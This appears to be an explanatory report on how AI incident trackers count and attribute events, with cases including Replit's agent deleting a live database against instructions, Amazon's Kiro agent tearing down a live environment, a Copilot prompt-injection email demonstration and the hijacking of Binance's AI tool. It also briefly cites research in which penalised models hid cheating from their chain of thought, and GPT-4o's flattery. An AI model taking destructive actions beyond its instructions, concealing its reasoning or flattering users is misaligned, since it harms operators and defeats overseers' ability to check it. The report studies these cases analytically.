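| The agent acted | 380 |
| The AI system was the target | 69 |
| A person acted on the system's output | 36 |
| Someone only elicited a response | 2 |

An incident belongs in the first row if the system took the consequential step without a human choice in between. An incident in which a lawyer files a chatbot's invented citations belongs in the third row. The distinction is sometimes hard to apply, and the researchers marked 113 records as debatable.

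Of the 380 records, 336 involve generative systems, and in 81 of those (24%) somebody suffered a real consequence. That percentage mostly reflects how events become public. Across the whole registry, the pattern is very strong:

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
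| A weakness that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

A single research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Without them, the share of records with real harm rises from 24% to 31%. If security researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, that share would fall, but agents would be no safer.

The same problem affects the registry's most quotable result, that real harm occurred in 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems and only 8% of those on assistants. Most of the assistant records are demonstrations and reported weaknesses. Among attacks in real use and failures without an attacker, real harm occurred in 30 of 33 records on fully autonomous systems and 6 of 7 on assistants, so the gap nearly disappears. Kumar and colleagues warn against treating the overall difference as an effect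 of autonomy.

The registry also indicates how narrow the federal definition is. Only 38 of its 487 records (about 8%) describe a generative agent that acted with no attacker involved. At most, those 38 would be control incidents of the usual kind, or fewer if some of the actions were not significant. These cases may still deserve more attention than they get. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 agent security tests, and found that every test depends on an attacker.

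The next table applies four inclusion rules to Anthropic's two episodes and two events from the registry. In the first registry event, in 2025, Replit's coding agent reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to make changes. In the second, the same year, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer. The table's answers are inferences from the rules, except for the registry's treatment of these two events.

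| Event | Control incident? | OECD | AI Incident Database | Agent Incident Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications | Almost certainly | Hazard | Borderline | Would qualify, probably without real harm |
| False murder tip | Probably | Hazard | Probably a near harm | Would qualify, probably without real harm |
| Replit's deleted database | Yes | Incident | Incident | Real harm |
| Copilot email demonstration | No, an attacker directed it | Hazard | Usually an issue | Demonstration only |

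The registry also has limits. The researchers' employer sells products for securing agents, a conflict of interest they disclose. The second person who checked the labels could see the first person's answers, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would agree independently. Like other trackers, the registry gives a campaign with thousands of victims one record.

### What public reports leave out

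For 390 of the 487 records, public sources don't show whether any safeguard worked. The agent's access to tools is marked unknown in all 487. These gaps support what *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) had argued a year earlier, that incident databases rely mostly on public information, which leaves out what an investigator would need to find a cause.

Ezell and colleagues sort causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data and standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the particular task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent perceived, understood, decided or acted. Several causes can contribute to one event. If an agent follows instructions on a malicious web page and sends private data to a stranger, the page is a contextual factor, and the failure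 to filter what the agent reads is a system factor.

The false tip could have had at least three causes. The instructions may have been too loose, the model may have believed that the website was part of a test, or it may have understood that the site was real and gone ahead anyway. The words of the tip are consistent with all three, so an investigator would need the exact instructions, the log of the model's actions and its chain of thought (the written reasoning that a model produces as it works). In its September review of other incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. An outsider probably could not have found that from news reports.

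The logs matter for counting incidents as well as explaining them. Nobody can tell whether an action was "uninstructed" without knowing the instructions, so the federal definition can't be applied reliably to most events in public trackers. Outsiders can discuss the question in the Philadelphia case only because Anthropic chose to describe its instructions.

Logs don't always show what caused an incident. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide what they were doing, so a chain of thought that shows no cheating may be misleading. Sometimes the developer can't be sure of the cause either. After an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in 2025, OpenAI could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause it.

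Ezell and colleagues want developers and the businesses that use agents to keep this information and give it to investigators on request, which would avoid publishing users' private data. Anthropic has taken a step towards this by commissioning METR, an independent evaluator, to review its incidents for an initial eight weeks. Hoefer points out that companies also have a reason to withhold information, because a candid account of what failed and when engineers knew about it is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

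## Three disputes over whether AI was to blame: Amazon, Binance and a Nebraska court case

In December 2025, an Amazon cloud service stopped working for about 13 hours after engineers let an AI agent make changes to it. Amazon accepts that the agent was involved but denies that AI was the cause. In October 2026, thieves stole billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in an attack that included hijacking one of the company's AI tools. In December 2026, a tracker listed a Nebraska court case as an AI incident, although the lawyer had denied using AI and the court had not settled whether AI was used.

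### Kiro and the cloud outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025. In February 2026, the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter who said that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had let Kiro change a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to GeekWire's summary of the report. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent fix problems without human intervention, and that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

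Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". Someone had set up a role, or set of permissions, incorrectly, and Amazon said the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. Amazon also called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 cloud regions, and no customer asked about it.

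The two accounts agree more than Amazon's tone suggests. Amazon did not deny in its reply that Kiro made the changes, and the original article had already included the "user error" explanation. They differ more sharply over a second outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. So there seems to have been a second event, and the dispute is over which part of Amazon it affected.

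The but-for test doesn't choose between the agent and the permissions, because the December outage probably needed both.

| | Permissions too broad | Permissions set correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro tries to delete the environment | Outage | The system blocks the deletion |
| Kiro or an engineer makes a smaller repair | No outage | No outage |

Only one of the four combinations leads to an outage, so a person's mistake over access rights and an AI agent's decision were both necessary causes. Each side has treated one of them as the whole explanation.

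The test is whether the harm probably would have happened without the AI system. Amazon's point that any tool could have caused the same harm doesn't settle this, because almost any failure could have happened without AI. An engineer with excessive permissions could have deleted the environment, but would usually look for a less drastic way to fix a live service.

Amazon's claim of coincidence could still be true. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, describes Kiro's action as a "teardown-and-replace" using CloudFormation, Amazon's standard tool for building cloud systems from a template. An engineer can order the same operation by hand. If the engineers had asked for a teardown-and-replace, Kiro only carried it out. A log of their instructions and Kiro's reasoning would be much better evidence than either side's summary.

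### How two trackers recorded it

The AI Incident Database's *Incidente 1442* (2026) says that Kiro "reportedly" deleted and recreated part of the environment, and also includes Amazon's denial. The event still counts toward the database's total of incidents.

The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) is less careful. Its machine-written explanation calls the event a malfunction of the AI tool, and its summary says that Kiro made "unauthorized changes". Neither side's account supports the word "unauthorized": the Financial Times's sources said engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and Amazon said the permissions were too loose. The summary also says AWS had at least two outages, which Amazon disputes.

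Under the AI Incident Database's current guide, whether the event did harm is a bigger obstacle to listing it than whether AI caused it. Atherton and McGregor presume that routine downtime is out of scope, and thirteen hours without a spending chart may be just routine downtime. So Amazon's statement that no customer complained matters more to whether the event counts than its statement about user error. The editors created the record in April 2026, six months before this version of the guide.

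The event doesn't clearly fit the federal definition of a control incident either, because Kiro seems to have used permissions it already had instead of bypassing a control. Anyone who counts it as one would have to argue that "don't delete a live service" was an implicit policy.

### The outages in March

Amazon had a similar dispute in March 2026, this time over its shopping site. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. One contributing factor was new uses of generative AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

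Fortune (2026) cites a CNBC report that the reference to AI was deleted from the document before the meeting. The document could therefore support or undermine labelling the incident an AI failure, depending on which version a researcher obtained. The deletion doesn't prove concealment, since investigators often rule out early suspicions.

Amazon said in another correction that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, that in that case "the cause was unrelated to AI", and that none of the incidents had involved AI-written code. In the same statement, it explained that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

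Those two claims are hard to reconcile unless "cause" means the reason the outage spread. Amazon says its systems let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. That explains the size of the outage, but the bad advice helps explain why it began.

The but-for test is harder to apply here than in the Kiro case. Without the AI tool, the engineer might have read the same outdated page and made the same mistake. However, Amazon's word "inferred" suggests that the page did not state the bad advice outright. If so, a person reading it might have noticed that something was missing. Settling the question would require comparing the page with the tool's answer.

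### Whose AI was it at Binance?

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance in late October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Futurism's November report on Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including the hijacking of an AI tool.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), security executive Ori Segal argues that this tool, which belonged to Binance rather than the attacker, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

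He usefully points out that a company that gives an AI tool access to its systems also gives intruders something to take over. AI can therefore matter in a cyberattack for reasons other than making the attacker more capable. But his argument is about what was new in the theft, which may differ from what was necessary. The thieves may have needed an old method and been able to manage without the new one.

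Atherton and McGregor offer editors three overlapping ways to analyse an event: misuse, failure and security. The table adds a fourth possibility, that AI made no difference.

| Description | What would make it true | Does it fit the theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of AI | Someone deliberately used AI to cause harm | Partly, although the AI belonged to the victim |
| AI failure | The tool did something contrary to its task or to reasonable expectations | Only if it should have refused or behaved differently |
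| AI security incident | An attacker exploited a weakness or unsafe permissions involving an AI system | Yes, on the public account |
| Ordinary security failure | Any program with the same access would have served the thieves equally well | Possible |

An investigator could decide between the last two by asking whether the thieves would have succeeded just as easily with a conventional program that had the same access. If so, AI was incidental, and the case would resemble the leak of employee data that the AI Incident Database excludes. If the thieves relied on the tool's ability to interpret requests or act on its own, AI was part of the cause. "AI security incident" is the best label on present evidence. "AI failure" would also imply that the tool malfunctioned, but a tool can work as designed even when a thief is using it.

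Counting the theft as an AI failure would add $6.3 billion to a tracker's total of financial losses from such failures. Federal officials would probably not count it as a control incident, because attackers were directing events. The loss is more than six times the $1 billion figure in California's SB 53, but that law's definition of a catastrophic risk also depends on what a frontier model does.

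*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a tracker of attackers' methods, collects cyberattacks "where attackers used AI". That phrase could be read to exclude an attack in which the only AI belonged to the victim, but the tracker's scope seems to be broader. One entry for March 2025 concerns fraudulent prompts to aixbt, an AI agent, and others concern criminals who hijacked access to someone else's language models.

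### Two citations in State v. Smith

On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious case citations in a brief for a criminal appeal, *State v. Smith*. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), the lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked them properly, but could not explain how they got into the brief. She said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that section.

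The court removed the citations and the arguments that depended on them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. It did not determine where the citations had come from, and did not need to, because lawyers must check their authorities whether or not they use AI.

Axis Intelligence still included the case among the 48 entries in its LLM Production Incident Tracker. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but named generative AI as the system involved. The tracker's published rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing where they came from, so including the case broke those rules even if the lawyer did use AI.

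Axis describes a screening process in which one step matches text and another uses a language model that must quote the document exactly. Editors can also add records themselves. Newsroom America could not establish how this case was added. If a judgment records a lawyer's denial of using "generative artificial intelligence", a text search will still find the phrase. Requiring an exact quotation doesn't prevent this error, because the quoted words can appear in a source that doesn't support the label.

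The lawyer's denial doesn't prove that AI wasn't involved, either. It covers only the writing of the section, so it could be true even if the citations came from AI, through an AI search tool or a colleague's notes.

### Why editors infer AI from fake citations

The Nebraska Supreme Court had faced a similar dispute nine months earlier in *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce case. One party said that generative AI had produced the many false citations and quotations in the other's brief. Legal AI Governance's entry for the case, in another tracker, lists the tool as "AI (unspecified)" and notes in the same field that the lawyer denied the claim.

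The evidence was stronger than in *Smith*. The court listed 22 problematic authorities, some of them invented cases and others real cases with invented quotations. *Nebraska High Court Sanctions Lawyer; Explanation For Errors ‘Lacks Credibility’* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judges did not believe the lawyer's explanations. They struck his brief, dismissed the appeal and referred him for discipline. Even so, they called the brief only "potentially AI-generated". Nebraska Public Media called the filings "AI-authored" without qualification in its headline, *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026).

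In some cases, no one has to infer AI's role. KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT* reports that New Mexico's highest court said ChatGPT had fabricated police testimony and witnesses in a murder appeal, and that the lawyer blamed the chatbot.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who keeps the best-known database of such rulings, has used a looser rule than the one Axis published. In 2025 he said his database covered decisions in which a court had found or implied that a party relied on invented material of this kind. *Prososki* would probably qualify under that rule, but *Smith* is more doubtful, because a reminder that lawyers must check their work with or without AI doesn't imply that AI was involved.

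It can be reasonable to infer that AI was used even when a lawyer denies it. Suppose 100 lawyers each file a brief containing invented cases, and AI invented the cases in 90 of the briefs. If 40% of those 90 lawyers deny that AI was involved, because they are lying or don't know, and the other 10 lawyers truthfully deny it, then 36 of the 46 denials, or 78%, are wrong.

With these invented figures, a denial lowers the probability that AI was involved from 90% to 78%. An editor who accepted every denial would leave out 36 real AI cases, while one who ignored them all would include 10 false ones, so ignoring them gives the more accurate total. But 10 lawyers would then be publicly listed for something they didn't do, which is a good reason not to state an inference as a fact.

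### Counting by strength of evidence

An editor can avoid the choice between including and excluding a doubtful case by grading it. *AI Hacking Incidents* had 289 reported attacks on 17 November 2026, each with one of three grades for the evidence that AI was used:

- **Confirmed** (146): the model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says that AI was used and has evidence, such as recovered prompts or the provider's own data.
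- **Strong** (110): a credible security firm or agency infers it from traces, such as code that looks as if a language model wrote it.
- **Suspected** (33): AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own claim.

A reader who requires confirmation would count 146 of the 289 attacks on the full list, just over half, while one who also accepts strong evidence would count 256. Readers can use the monthly list on the same page to check whether the grade of evidence affects the trend.

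| Evidence required | 2023 and 2024 | January 2025 to 17 November 2026 | Total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 15 | 131 | 146 | 8.7 times |
| Confirmed or strong | 26 | 230 | 256 | 8.8 times |
| Any grade | 32 | 257 | 289 | 8.0 times |

The total is nearly twice as high under the loosest standard as under the strictest, but the increase over time is about the same under all three. So doubtful cases don't explain the rise, though better detection or more reporting still could.

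Whether an attack is graded "confirmed" also depends on who can confirm it. Eight of the 14 confirmed attacks from 2024 involved ChatGPT. OpenAI can see what people type into ChatGPT, but nobody can monitor a model that criminals run on their own computers. The models of a provider that looks for abuse and publishes what it finds will therefore appear in more confirmed attacks than those of a provider that does neither.

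An incident confirmed by one party may still lack independent corroboration. Of the 289 attacks, only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers. Another 201 were reported by one, and 31 are known only through an incident database. A second database that copies one of those 31 entries adds no new evidence.

Applied to the disputed cases, the same scale gives an awkward result. The grades in this table are inferences from the published definitions.

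| Event | Evidence that AI was involved | Likely grade | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico appeal | The lawyer and the court both say so | Confirmed | Little |
| Kiro outage | Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved | Confirmed | Whether AI caused the outage |
| Binance theft | The victim's own investigation | Confirmed | Whether the AI made a difference |
| *Prososki* | An opponent's allegation and the court's "potentially" | Suspected | Whether anyone used AI |
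| *Smith* | The fictitious citations themselves | Suspected at most | Whether anyone used AI |

Kiro and Binance would both be graded "confirmed", although people disagree strongly about how to describe them. The grade shows whether AI was used, not whether it caused the harm. *AI Hacking Incidents* partly addresses this by separately recording how much of each attack the AI carried out. AI ran 25 attacks on its own and 67 semi-autonomously, and it assisted a person in the other 197. A general tracker would need a similar field for causation, with "disputed" as one of the options.

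### Who benefits from each label

Amazon had an interest in calling the Kiro outage user error because it sells agentic tools as well as operating the service that failed. Its cloud customers might hesitate to buy an agent with a reputation for deleting live systems. A company that had bought the agent from someone else would have the opposite incentive, since its customers might blame the supplier if it called the outage an AI failure. Carmakers make a similar choice when they attribute crashes to the driver even though driver assistance was in use.

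Quinn argues that Amazon protected its AI's reputation by harming that of its engineers. He could not recall the company ever demanding that the Financial Times correct its coverage of a routine outage, yet it published two posts demanding corrections in three weeks when the reports mentioned AI. This is decent evidence that Amazon cares how the outages are labelled, but it doesn't show that its label is wrong. Quinn also has an audience that enjoys criticism of Amazon, and he says he has not used Kiro at scale.

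Labelling an incident an AI failure affects its publicity more than its remedy. After the December outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. A second person might have caught either an agent's bad decision or an engineer's mistake in setting permissions.

Attributing a false citation to AI changes how a lawyer's conduct looks more than it changes the lawyer's duty to check citations. A lawyer who blames a chatbot seems careless rather than dishonest, but also admits that nobody checked the chatbot's work. Denying AI use avoids that admission, but the lawyer must then explain where the cases came from. The opposing side has the clearest reason to allege AI use, because the allegation casts doubt on everything else in the brief.

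Whether an insurer would want the Binance theft classified as an AI failure depends on the policy. If the policy excludes losses caused by AI, the insurer would save money by classifying the theft as an AI failure, while Binance would prefer to call it ordinary theft. If the policy covers AI failures but excludes theft, each would prefer the other label. In either case, one side could cite a tracker's entry in a dispute over a large claim, even though the tracker's editors had done no investigation of their own.

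Critics of AI and companies that sell protection against it both benefit when more events count as AI failures. Trackers benefit too, because a longer list makes them look more comprehensive. Newsroom America published its account of the Nebraska entry in a series about AI going off script, even though it acknowledged that it couldn't tell whether AI had made the tracker's mistake.
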